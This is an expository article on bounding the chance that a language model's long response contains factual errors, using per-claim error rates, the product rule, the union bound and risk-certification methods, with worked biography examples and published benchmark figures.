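# Bounding hallucination in a whole response from the error rates of its claims

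## Claims, responses and the error rates that connect them

Large language models often answer a question with several paragraphs containing many factual claims, some of which may be false even when the rest are true. Researchers who measure factual accuracy therefore usually break an answer into short claims, check each one, and report the share that fail. Someone who relies on the answer wants to know how likely the whole text is to be free of errors, or nearly so. Calculating that probability from the share of failed claims requires some probability theory and some assumptions, and researchers disagree about the assumptions.

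Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a chemist, and the reply makes ten statements, including a birth date, a birthplace, a doctorate, an employer and a prize. In earlier tests, 5% of the model's statements in biographies were false. From that rate alone, we can conclude only that the chance of this biography containing a mistake is between 5% and 50%.

A claim is a short statement from a response that a checker can judge true or false without the rest of the response. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so a hallucinated claim is a false one, whether it contradicts the user's prompt or the outside world. (Other researchers reserve the word for text with no basis in the training data, which is a different test, since training data can be wrong.) The per-claim error rate, p, is the probability that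 a claim is false, averaged over a stated set of prompts and claims. The rate depends on that set, so a rate measured on biographies of Nobel laureates is a poor guide to the rate for biographies of village mayors.

Any-error risk is the probability that a response contains at least one false claim. Many-error risk is the probability that it contains at least some larger stated number of them, such as three. The expected number of errors is the average number of false claims per response, over many responses of the same kind.

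### What ten 5% risks add up to

The expected number is the easy part. Picture a table with 100 rows, one for each of 100 ten-claim biographies, and ten columns, one for each claim. Write a 1 in a cell if that claim is false and a 0 if it is true. At a 5% error rate each column holds five 1s, so the table holds fifty, and the average row has half an error. In symbols, let Xᵢ be 1 if claim i is false and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the probability that it is false. The number of errors is N = X₁ + … + Xₙ, and

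E[N] = E[X₁] + … + E[Xₙ] = p₁ + … + pₙ.

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, no matter how the terms depend on one another, and the pᵢ need not be equal.

Any-error risk depends on how the fifty 1s are distributed across the table's rows. If five rows contain ten 1s each, the other 95 biographies have no errors and any-error risk is 5%. If fifty rows contain a single 1 each, it is 50%. Both layouts have exactly five 1s in every column, so each claim's own risk is the same. Any-error risk can't be below 5%, because the birth date alone is wrong in five biographies, and it can't exceed 50%, because fifty errors can affect at most fifty biographies. If the errors were independent, it would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Many-error risk also depends on the layout, since 5% of biographies have three or more errors in the first and none do in the second.

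The two layouts have the same marginal probabilities but different conditional ones. A marginal probability is the chance that a claim is false when nothing is known about the other claims, and it is 5% for every claim in both layouts. A conditional probability is the chance given some further fact. If the birth date is wrong, the chance that the birthplace is also wrong is 100% in the first layout and 0% in the second. Two claims are independent if learning whether one is false doesn't change the probability that the other is. Full independence among ten claims also requires that no combination of known errors among some of them changes the probabilities for the rest.

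Errors can be independent within each topic and still be correlated overall. Suppose nine in ten requests concern well-known people, on whom the model gets 1% of claims wrong, and one in ten concerns an obscure person, on whom it gets 41% wrong, so the overall error rate is 5%. Suppose also that errors are independent within each group, which statisticians call conditional independence given the topic. If a checker who doesn't know which group a biography belongs to finds a wrong birth date, the chance that the subject is obscure rises from 10% to 82%, and the chance that the birthplace is also wrong rises from 5% to about 34%. The model's lack of information about the person is a common cause, a single fault that makes several claims wrong together.

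Those numbers are invented, but the same pattern appears in real data. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked biographies written by ChatGPT against Wikipedia and found that the share of supported facts fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer in training text. They also found that facts late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones. This may be because common facts such as nationality come first, or because early mistakes lead to later ones. If early mistakes do lead to later ones, errors would not be independent even within a single topic.

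*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a well-calibrated model, before any later training against falsehoods, must invent pattern-free facts at a rate of at least roughly the fraction of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Kalai and colleagues (2025) extended the result to prompts and to "I don't know" answers. If 20% of birthdays appear once, such a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Both results are lower bounds on how often a model errs, and neither addresses how the errors of separate claims combine in a whole response. The 2024 proof allows at most one such fact per document, and the 2025 framework counts a biography with any falsehoods as a single error, though Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that degrees of error would be natural.

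### How evaluators extract and judge claims

The usual method goes back to *FActScore*. Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which adds a search engine, for a biography of each. Starting from a machine-made draft, annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. Other annotators then marked each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. A biography had between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the system. The score, meaning the share of facts supported, was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI.

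Subtracting such a score from 100% can overstate p, because the score's denominator includes irrelevant facts. For PerplexityAI, which often copied irrelevant facts from its search results, the subtraction gives 28.5%, but only about 15% of the relevant facts were unsupported. An unsupported fact also isn't necessarily false. Of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI facts that Min and colleagues examined, 13 contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Seven more could be judged unsupported only by reading whole pages, often because Wikipedia didn't mention the fact where it would be expected to. Five were subjective remarks, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one involved an inconsistency within Wikipedia. On the tenth of the data that two people labelled, they agreed on 88% to 96% of labels. That is good for work of this kind, but the disagreement of 4% to 12% ranges from slightly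 below the 5% rate in the chemist example to more than double it.

Human checking cost $4 a biography, so the same team built an automatic version in which a language model judges each fact using retrieved Wikipedia passages. They reported an error below 2%, measured as the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, so mistakes on single facts can cancel out. This cancellation doesn't affect p, but it can hide errors in the measured any-error risk. Suppose all fifty errors in the earlier 100 biographies are in five of them, and a judge misses two errors in each of those five but wrongly fails one true claim in each of ten clean biographies. The count of false claims is still fifty, so p is exactly right, but the measured any-error risk rises from 5% to 15%.

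Current systems still extract claims and then judge them, using language models for both steps. *Beyond Precision* (2026) takes its extraction procedure from an earlier system, VeriScore, and has a model judge each claim against retrieved evidence. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that replaces pronouns and partial names so that each claim can stand alone. It then computes the probability that each claim is true from the passages that support or contradict it. Claims with a probability of exactly one half get a third label, "unverified", and an evaluator has to decide whether to count them as errors.

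Some methods use no outside source. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that sample several answers to the same prompt, score each claim by how consistently the answers support it, and combine the claim scores into one score for the response. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. If the combined score is a plain average, a score of 0.95 over ten claims is at best an estimate of the share that are true, and the chance that all ten are true may be far lower.

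### How the extractor changes the rate

Splitting a response into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This sentence splits easily into one claim about each state, but an extractor could also produce "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban", "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists".

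Suppose the part about New York is false and the rest is true. If the sentence is left whole, it is one claim with an error rate of 100%. Splitting it by state gives two claims and a rate of 50%, and adding the three extra claims lowers the rate to 20%. The sentence contains one error in every case. So p means little without the number of claims that came from the same extractor. Multiplying the 20% rate from the five-claim extraction by the count of one from the unsplit sentence would give an expected 0.2 errors, when there is one. Extra splitting can also change the number of errors. If the extractor also derived "New York restricts plastic bags" from the false part, one mistake would become two false claims.

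Extraction can also turn a true sentence into a false claim. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence reports that John Smith supported government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out that context and may fail the check because Smith opposes regulation elsewhere. Their own extractor, Claimify, first drops unverifiable content, then looks for ambiguity, and finally splits what is left into claims, with any inferred context in brackets. It discards any sentence whose meaning readers would be unlikely to agree on, even if parts of the sentence are clear. In their tests, it discarded at most 5.4% of sentences for this reason. The rule is sensible for fact-checking, but a bound on errors among extracted claims doesn't cover errors in the discarded sentences.

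*FActScore* weights every fact equally, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) criticizes this and proposes measures that give important claims more weight. It also cites earlier findings that scores change with how a response is split into claims.

### Pooled and response-averaged rates

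Even with the extractor and judge fixed, there are two ways to average claim error rates. Suppose one response has two claims, one of them false, and another has eighteen claims, all true. Pooling the claims gives 1 false claim in 20, a rate of 5%. Averaging the two responses' error rates gives (50% + 0%) / 2 = 25%. The pooled rate is the chance that a claim drawn at random from all the claims is false. The response-averaged rate is the chance of drawing a false claim if one first draws a response at random and then a claim from it. The two rates agree when all responses have the same number of claims, or when a response's error rate is uncorrelated with its number of claims.

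The pooled rate is the right one for calculating the expected number of errors. The two responses average ten claims and 0.5 errors, which matches 10 × 5%. Multiplying by 25% would give 2.5 errors, five times too many. But the formal definition in *FActScore* averages over responses and leaves out prompts that the model declined to answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, describes the same score as supported facts divided by all facts, which reads as a pooled rate. A published score may be either, so it's worth finding out which before using it in a calculation.

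OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model, gives both a claim-level and a response-level figure for four models in the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The first three columns below come from that chart, and the last column follows from them if the claim rate is pooled.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Implied errors per response |
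|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

The o3 model has a slightly lower claim-level error rate than GPT-4o but a slightly higher response-level one. Its answers are longer, which may be why. Responses average about one error each, but only a fifth contain a major error. Most of the errors may have been minor, or they may have been concentrated in a few bad answers, and the data in these columns don't distinguish between these explanations.

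OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) still used the word "major" in December 2025. By August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) had dropped it, giving the percentage of responses in which a grading model with web access found at least one factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, likewise defines a "response-level hallucination rate" by whether the model makes any error. Both rates measure any-error risk directly, but on prompts that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, including conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. OpenAI warns in both documents that the rates don't reflect ordinary use.

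## The case for multiplying: treating claims as independent

OpenAI could report the risk that a response contains any error directly because it had graded whole responses. An evaluator who has only a per-claim error rate must calculate that risk, and the simplest way is to multiply the claims' chances of being true and subtract the product from one.

If claim i is false with probability pᵢ, it is true with probability 1 − pᵢ. When errors are independent, the probability that all n claims are true is the product of these chances. In every other case the response contains at least one false claim, so

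any-error risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

This is the product rule. If every claim has the same error rate p, the probability of at least one error among n claims is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 40% for the ten-claim biography of the chemist. The table gives this probability for other error rates and numbers of claims.

| Claims in the response | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
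|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% | 65.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% | 87.8% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% | 92.3% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The risk that a response contains at least one error grows almost in proportion to the number of claims while the risk is small. It then levels off, because further errors in a response that already has one don't add to that risk.

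### What the rule is good for

The rule's main advantage is that it needs very little data. An evaluator can take one error rate from a benchmark, count the claims in a planned response, and estimate the chance that the response contains a mistake, without grading any responses of that length. The estimate is often a useful correction to the impression that high per-claim accuracy gives. If a model gets 99% of claims right and its errors are independent, about two in five of its fifty-claim responses will contain at least one mistake.

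Real responses show the effect of length too. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, sorted responses from the model Kimi K3 into four groups by number of claims. The share of responses with at least one unconfirmed claim rose from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most, while the share of claims that were unconfirmed stayed between 3.6% and 4.6%. Unconfirmed claims include those the checkers couldn't verify, so some may be true. Harder questions probably don't explain the rise, even if they get longer answers, because they would normally increase the claim-level rate too, and it barely changed. The figures are good evidence that length matters, but not that claims are independent, since most kinds of dependence would also make the risk of at least one error rise with length.

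The rule also gives the per-claim error rate needed to meet a target for the whole response. To keep the risk of any error at or below δ over n claims, the per-claim rate must be at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n). For a 5% target, that is 0.26% with twenty claims and 0.10% with fifty. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, derive the same expression for a system that checks each reasoning step and retries the ones it rejects. In their analysis, the limit applies to errors among accepted steps. More retries make the system less likely to get stuck, but they don't make an accepted step more likely to be right.

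For a fixed error rate p per claim, the chance of an error-free response falls to s at n = ln(s) / ln(1 − p) claims. At a 5% error rate, the chance reaches one half at about 14 claims, and at 1% it does so at about 69. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes. They assume independent errors and a constant error rate only for this calculation, and their experiments show that the rate isn't constant.

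Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, are just as careful. They work at Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling company, and apply the rule to outputs such as a bill of materials. If each of ten items is right with probability 0.9, the whole list is right with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and it contains one error on average. They use this to argue for reducing errors before a system assembles its output. They also state that language models break the independence assumption, because a constraint misread early on can spoil every item that depends on it. So they call the formula "an intuition pump" and not a precise bound, and they don't estimate the correlation. (They add that clustered errors could make a flawless list less likely than the formula gives, though at fixed per-item rates clustering generally makes it more likely.)

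### LeCun's argument about long answers

In the best-known use of the formula, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that today's language models have no long-term future. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feed it back in before producing the next. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. On his slide, he calls such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

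That slide didn't mention independence, but in an interview the same month (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called it "a very strong assumption". In a talk at New York University, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) added the words "assuming independence of errors" to the slide and kept the conclusion.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the example of a 1% error rate per token, which makes an error about 86% likely within 200 tokens, or a paragraph or two. That looks alarming partly because tokens are so small. If a typical claim takes 25 tokens, a 1% error rate per token makes 22% of claims false, while a 5% error rate per claim corresponds to only about 0.2% per token. The formula is the same in either unit, but a guessed per-token rate e is much harder to check than a measured per-claim rate p.

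Critics have questioned whether every token is equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only some 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. They replace the single rate with two, so that an answer with k "key" tokens is correct with probability of about

(1 − e_key)ᵏ(1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

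where e_non, the error rate of the ordinary tokens, approaches zero. If k grows much more slowly than n, reliability falls more slowly than LeCun's formula implies. If k stops growing altogether, reliability eventually stops falling.

Uneven rates don't help by themselves, because for a given average, a response with independent errors is most likely to be free of them when all the rates are equal. Suppose that two of the chemist's ten claims are each false with probability 25% and the other eight are certainly true. The average is still 5%, but the product rule now gives 44% instead of 40%. The optimistic result depends entirely on key tokens becoming rarer as the text gets longer. That may happen in a long argument that rests on a few decisions. It is less plausible for a biography, since Arbuzov and colleagues count factual claims among the key tokens, and a biography with ten times as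 many claims has about ten times as many places to go wrong. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so their decay curves are conjectures rather than fits to data.

Another objection is that models can recover from mistakes. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a program wrapped around the model could check for errors and backtrack. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumption that an error is permanent, and proposes testing a model in which the system can go off track and return. If a system goes off track at 1% of steps and gets back on at 10% of the steps it spends off track, in the long run it will be on track about 91% of the time, whereas LeCun's formula would put its chance of still being correct close to zero.

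This objection is strong when only the end result counts, as in a proof or a calculation. It is weaker for a biography, where a wrong birth date stays wrong even if the next nine claims are right. Correction reduces the risk of any error only if the model removes the false claim before the reader sees it, and a p measured on finished answers already reflects such corrections. Self-correction is therefore a reason to expect a lower p, but it doesn't change the multiplication. It also seems to be difficult for models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) cites growing evidence that models have only a limited ability to fix their errors without outside feedback, and hypothesizes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to fix.

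Experiments have also found that accuracy can fall faster than the exponential decay (1 − e)ⁿ. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models repetitive tasks without access to tools, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet or adding long integers. An answer counted as correct only if every position was right. This faster-than-exponential fall happened on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed close to perfect for short tasks and then collapsed around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 steps.

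Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps aren't independent. Their curves rule out a constant error rate, but independent errors could produce the same shape if longer tasks raised the error rate at every step. Copying letters also differs from recalling facts. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that LeCun's formula must be too pessimistic, because in these tasks an error rate estimated from short strings would have been far too optimistic for long ones.

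### A condition weaker than independence

LeCun's argument doesn't need independence, which he calls a strong assumption, because the product form can hold without it. Bachmann and Nagarajan restate the argument using the probability that a token is wrong given that every token before it is correct. If that probability is about e at every token, the chance that an n-token answer is fully correct is about (1 − e)ⁿ, however the errors depend on one another.

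The same reasoning works for claims. Let Tᵢ mean that claim i is true, and read the bar in P(A | B) as "given". The chain rule of probability, which holds for any events, states that

P(all n claims true) = P(T₁) × P(T₂ | T₁) × … × P(Tₙ | T₁, …, Tₙ₋₁).

Each factor is one minus the probability that a claim is false given that all earlier claims are true. If this conditional probability is at most pᵢ for every claim i, the product is at least ∏(1 − pᵢ), so any-error risk is at most 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). The product rule then gives an upper bound on the risk instead of its exact value. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves this for systems that classify network traffic in one stage and identify the type of attack in the next. Liu and colleagues use the same step for chains of reasoning.

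The condition often holds when errors share a common cause. In the earlier mixture of well-known and obscure people, a correct birth date makes it more likely that the subject is well known, so the chance of a wrong birthplace falls from 5% to about 3.5%. Each further correct claim lowers the risk of error in the next one, so the product rule's 40% is an upper bound on the chance that a ten-claim biography contains an error.

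The product rule underestimates the risk of any error if true claims make later errors more likely. In the earlier example, where 50 of 100 biographies contain exactly one error each, five have a wrong birth date. Of the other 95, five have a wrong birthplace, which is 5.3%. Only 55 biographies are still free of errors before the tenth claim, and that claim is wrong in five of them, so the conditional error rate has risen to 9.1%. The true risk of any error is 50%, but the product rule gives 40%. A real model would be unlikely to spread its errors this evenly, but the 5% error rate alone doesn't rule it out.

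Each factor in the chain-rule product assumes that the response has been correct so far, so the product doesn't depend on what the model does after its first false claim. Errors triggered by the first error therefore don't change any-error risk, but they do raise many-error risk and can badly distort p.

Suppose a model gets each claim wrong with probability 5% until its first mistake, and with probability 90% after that. For ten claims, the any-error risk is 40%, the same as if the error rate had stayed at 5% throughout. But the average response has 2.2 errors instead of 0.5, so an evaluator who checks all the claims will measure a per-claim rate of 22%. Putting 22% into the product rule gives an any-error risk of 91%. This bound is valid but nearly useless, because most of the errors counted in the 22% come after a response's first error and so don't add to the any-error risk.

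We therefore need the error rate for claims made while the response is still free of errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports separate error rates for claims that follow a supported claim and claims that follow an unsupported one. The first is closer to what we need, but it accounts for only one earlier claim, not all of them.

### Error rates from isolated questions

Many published error rates come from short factual questions, each asked by itself. These rates may be too low for the product rule, even though they contain no triggered errors. The rule's condition concerns a claim that comes after other true claims in a long answer, where a model may be less accurate than when it answers a single question.

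Sinha and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them turn by turn to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with correct ones, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start. For these models, a calculation that applied the first-turn error rate to every turn would have understated the risk of at least one error. Planting wrong answers in the history reduced accuracy further, except in models that reasoned before answering. This further decline doesn't change the risk of at least one error, because it occurs only after a model has already made one.

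The running-total task requires no outside knowledge. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared answers to the same factual questions asked alone and as part of a more complex request, using 16 models and 600 queries. The two sets of answers disagreed systematically. For example, a model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it but get it wrong in an account of his life.

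The tester also chooses the facts in an isolated question, while the model chooses which facts to include in a biography. It may keep to facts it knows well or add details it doesn't know, so the error rate on short questions could be too high or too low for a biography. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that the share of correct facts falls as responses get longer, and *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) cites earlier work in which later claims were often less accurate. Kimi K3's nearly constant rate on financial tasks suggests that the decline isn't universal.

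A rate measured inside long answers is better, but it is normally an average over early and late claims, and the condition has to hold for each claim separately. If the risk after a correct start is 2% for early claims and 8% for late ones, an average of 5% is too low for the late ones, and the product rule can give a figure slightly below the true risk.

To estimate the conditional probabilities that the proof needs, an evaluator could take a set of long answers, check the claims in order, and stop at the first false one in each answer. The error rate for the tenth claim would then come only from answers whose first nine claims were true. But an evaluator with enough ten-claim answers to do this could instead count how many contain no errors.

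## The case for adding: bounds that hold under any dependence

Evaluators who don't have such a collection of whole answers can still put an upper limit on the probability that an answer contains any error by adding its claims' error probabilities. Unlike multiplying the claims' chances of being true, this requires no assumption about how errors depend on one another.

The argument that capped the chemist's risk at 50% works for any set of responses: each faulty response contains at least one error, so there can't be more faulty responses than errors. Dividing both counts by the number of responses gives

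any-error risk = P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] = p₁ + … + pₙ.

This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. When statisticians use it to combine several tests, they call the method a Bonferroni correction. The union bound needs only ordinary error rates, measured over all claims, while the product rule needs error rates measured only where all earlier claims in the response are correct.

There is also a lower limit. Every response in which claim i is false contains an error, so any-error risk is at least as large as each pᵢ. Together,

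max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ any-error risk ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

For ten claims at 5%, this is the range of 5% to 50% from the chemist's biography. Both ends are also possible when the rates are unequal. To see why, suppose a pointer stops at a random place on a circle of circumference 1. Each claim has an arc of length pᵢ and is false when the pointer stops inside that arc. If all the arcs start at the same point, the shorter ones lie inside the longest, so any-error risk equals the largest pᵢ. A claim is then wrong only when every claim with a higher rate is also wrong. If the arcs lie end to end without overlapping, no two claims are wrong together, and the risk equals the sum of the rates. If the rates add up to 1 or more, the arcs can cover the whole circle, so that some claim is always wrong.

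Mixing the two arrangements in different proportions gives every value in between. So no formula that uses only the pᵢ can give a narrower range.

The difference between the sum and the true risk is the average number of errors per response beyond the first. In the earlier example where five biographies out of 100 had ten errors each, each bad biography had nine errors beyond the first. That is 45 per 100 biographies, or 0.45 per biography, which is the difference between the 50% bound and the 5% risk. The union bound is exact if no response contains more than one error, and it becomes looser as errors cluster.

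### The price of dropping independence

The table compares the union bound with the product rule and with the lowest risk that the same error rates allow.

| Claims and error rate | Lowest possible risk | Product rule | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 at 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 at 1% | 1% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 10 at 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 at 5% | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

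When the claims' error rates have a small sum, adding gives almost the same result as multiplying, so the independence assumption that multiplying requires is hardly worth defending. If errors are independent, the sum exceeds the true risk by at most half its square, which is about an eighth of a percentage point for a sum of 5%. An evaluator who wants the risk of any error across twenty claims to be below 5% needs a per-claim rate of 0.25% by adding and 0.26% by multiplying.

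The bound gives no information once the sum of the error rates reaches one, which happens at 20 claims with a 5% error rate or 100 claims with a 1% rate. The proof needs only the average number of errors per response and works for responses of different lengths, so the implied errors per response in the earlier table of GPT-5 figures are union bounds. For gpt-5-thinking, at most about 34% of the responses can have contained an incorrect claim, major or minor. For o3 and GPT-4o, the average was at least one error per response, so the bound is uninformative.

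Errors that trigger further errors make it useless sooner, as in the earlier example where ten claims contained 2.2 errors on average.

Even when the claims' error rates sum to more than 1, the sum still limits the probability of many errors. The sum is E[N], the expected number of errors in a response. Each response with at least k errors adds at least k to the total number of errors, so P(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N]/k. Fifty claims with a 5% error rate give 2.5 errors on average, so at most half of such responses contain five or more errors and at most a quarter contain ten or more, however the errors cluster.

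### Splitting an error budget

Designers can also use the union bound in reverse. They set a budget δ, the highest any-error risk they will accept, and divide it among the claims, giving claim i an allowance δᵢ. If every claim's error probability is within its allowance, the any-error risk is at most δ. The allowances are usually equal. In Li's example, each stage of a three-stage system with a 10% budget gets about 3.3%.

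The error budget need not be divided equally among the claims, because the bound depends only on the total. Suppose nine of the chemist's ten claims have an error probability of 0.2% and the tenth, about a prize, has 3%. The total is 4.8%, so the biography fits within a 5% budget, but a rule that allowed each claim 0.5% would reject the prize claim. Li proves that equal shares are best for the product-form bound, which requires the stronger condition on errors after a correct start. In tests with two stages, an equal division also did slightly better than 70–30 divisions when the budget was 5%, and tied with one of them at 10%.

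An error budget can be hard to meet. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which studies outputs such as extracted names and short factual answers, points out that if a model's error rate is above the target, no method applied afterwards can reach the target unless the system often declines to answer. Splitting a budget across claims makes this worse, because each claim's allowance shrinks as the response gets longer. If a model gets 5% of claims wrong and the allowance is 0.5%, even a perfect error detector must remove about 4.5% of all claims. A real detector also removes true claims, and it removes more of them as the allowance gets stricter.

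### What the individual bounds must satisfy

The union bound holds under any dependence, but only if each pᵢ is a valid upper limit on the error probability of its claim. If one pᵢ is three percentage points too low, the sum may be too low by the same amount. An average error rate can be too low for a particular person. In the earlier mixture of well-known and obscure people, the overall error rate of 5% gives a correct bound of 50% for a biography drawn at random from all requests. For an obscure person, on whom the model gets 41% of claims wrong, the sum is 4.1, which is not a useful bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

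The limits also come from finite samples, so each one has some chance of being too low. Suppose an evaluator tests ten types of claim (birth dates, birthplaces and so on) and calculates a limit for each with 95% confidence, meaning that the procedure sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the ten limits is too low can be as high as 50%. To guarantee 95% confidence in all ten together, the evaluator needs 99.5% confidence in each. Li proves a general version, in which the failure probabilities of all the estimates add up and the estimates may depend on one another in any way.

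This takes a lot of data. To show with 99.5% confidence that one type of claim has an error rate below 0.5%, an evaluator must check about 1,060 examples and find no errors. For ten such types, that means about 1,060 error-free ten-claim biographies. An evaluator who recorded only whether each whole biography had an error would need just 59 error-free biographies to show with 95% confidence that any-error risk is below 5%.

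Adding the claims' error rates is wasteful if graded responses of the right kind are available. It is useful when they aren't, for example when the error rates come from separate tests or when a system combines claims in ways nobody has graded yet.

### Claim Graph Risk Control

*CGRiC*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces Claim Graph Risk Control for answers made of many parts, such as summaries with citations or chains of reasoning. The method breaks an answer into claims that a checker can verify and maps how they depend on one another. It gives each claim a calibrated risk bound and combines these bounds into a limit on the probability that any incorrect claim passes verification. If the limit is above the target, the system repairs the doubtful claim, often by changing one word, and keeps the rest of the answer.

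That guarantee concerns errors that escape the checker, so the probabilities to add are smaller than p. Suppose 5% of claims are false and the checker passes 10% of the false ones. Then 0.5% of claims are false and undetected. Multiplying these rates doesn't require independence, because the 10% is the checker's miss rate on false claims. Adding 0.5% for each of ten claims gives at most a 5% chance that the response contains an undetected false claim. If the extractor also loses or distorts a false statement in 1% of responses, the limit rises to 6%. These numbers are illustrative, but *CGRiC* also models extraction noise and imperfect verifiers.

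Such a limit covers all the responses a system produces, but readers see only the ones it releases. If the system withholds half its responses and 6% of all responses contain undetected errors, 12% of the released responses could contain errors.

The per-claim bounds in *CGRiC* come from a statistic called information lift. *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) defines a token's lift as its log probability under the full model minus its log probability under a "skeleton", a more generic baseline such as a smoothed version of the model. A common word like "the" has a lift near zero, since both assign it a similar probability. If the model gives the gene name "BRCA1" a probability of 0.10 and the skeleton gives it 0.01, the lift is about 2.3. The system sets negative values to zero and caps very large ones so that a few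 rare tokens can't dominate the average. It then averages the lift over the whole output, answers if the average is above a threshold, and abstains otherwise.

On eight datasets, Akter and colleagues report that their system could answer 77% of the time at a 2% error rate, ten percentage points more often than the best earlier method they tested. But lift measures how much more probable a token is under the model than under the baseline, and a wrong token can have high lift. The lift of "BRCA1" is 2.3 even if it is the wrong gene. The threshold formula in their calibration algorithm uses the average lift, estimates of its spread and the confidence level, but not the target error rate or any record of which outputs were wrong. Limiting lift therefore limits error only if high lift goes with correctness, which only labelled outputs can establish.

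*Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares the probability of an answer with and without the retrieved documents, and calls the result "a score, not a truth label". The labels come from a separate annotation rule, which can mark a response as faulty if it has any unsupported claim. The certified risk is relative to that rule.

Claim Graph Risk Control uses conditional independence between claims to tighten its certificates when that structure has been validated, which is difficult to do. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) tests pairs of neighbouring claims for redundancy, and two claims pass if neither entails nor contradicts the other. Failing the test suggests that conditional independence doesn't hold, but passing doesn't establish that it does, as the paper acknowledges. "The chemist was born in Lyon" and "the chemist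 was born in France" fail because the first entails the second. A birth date and a birthplace pass, but a source about another person with the same name would make both wrong. Without better evidence of conditional independence, it is safer to add the claims' error rates.

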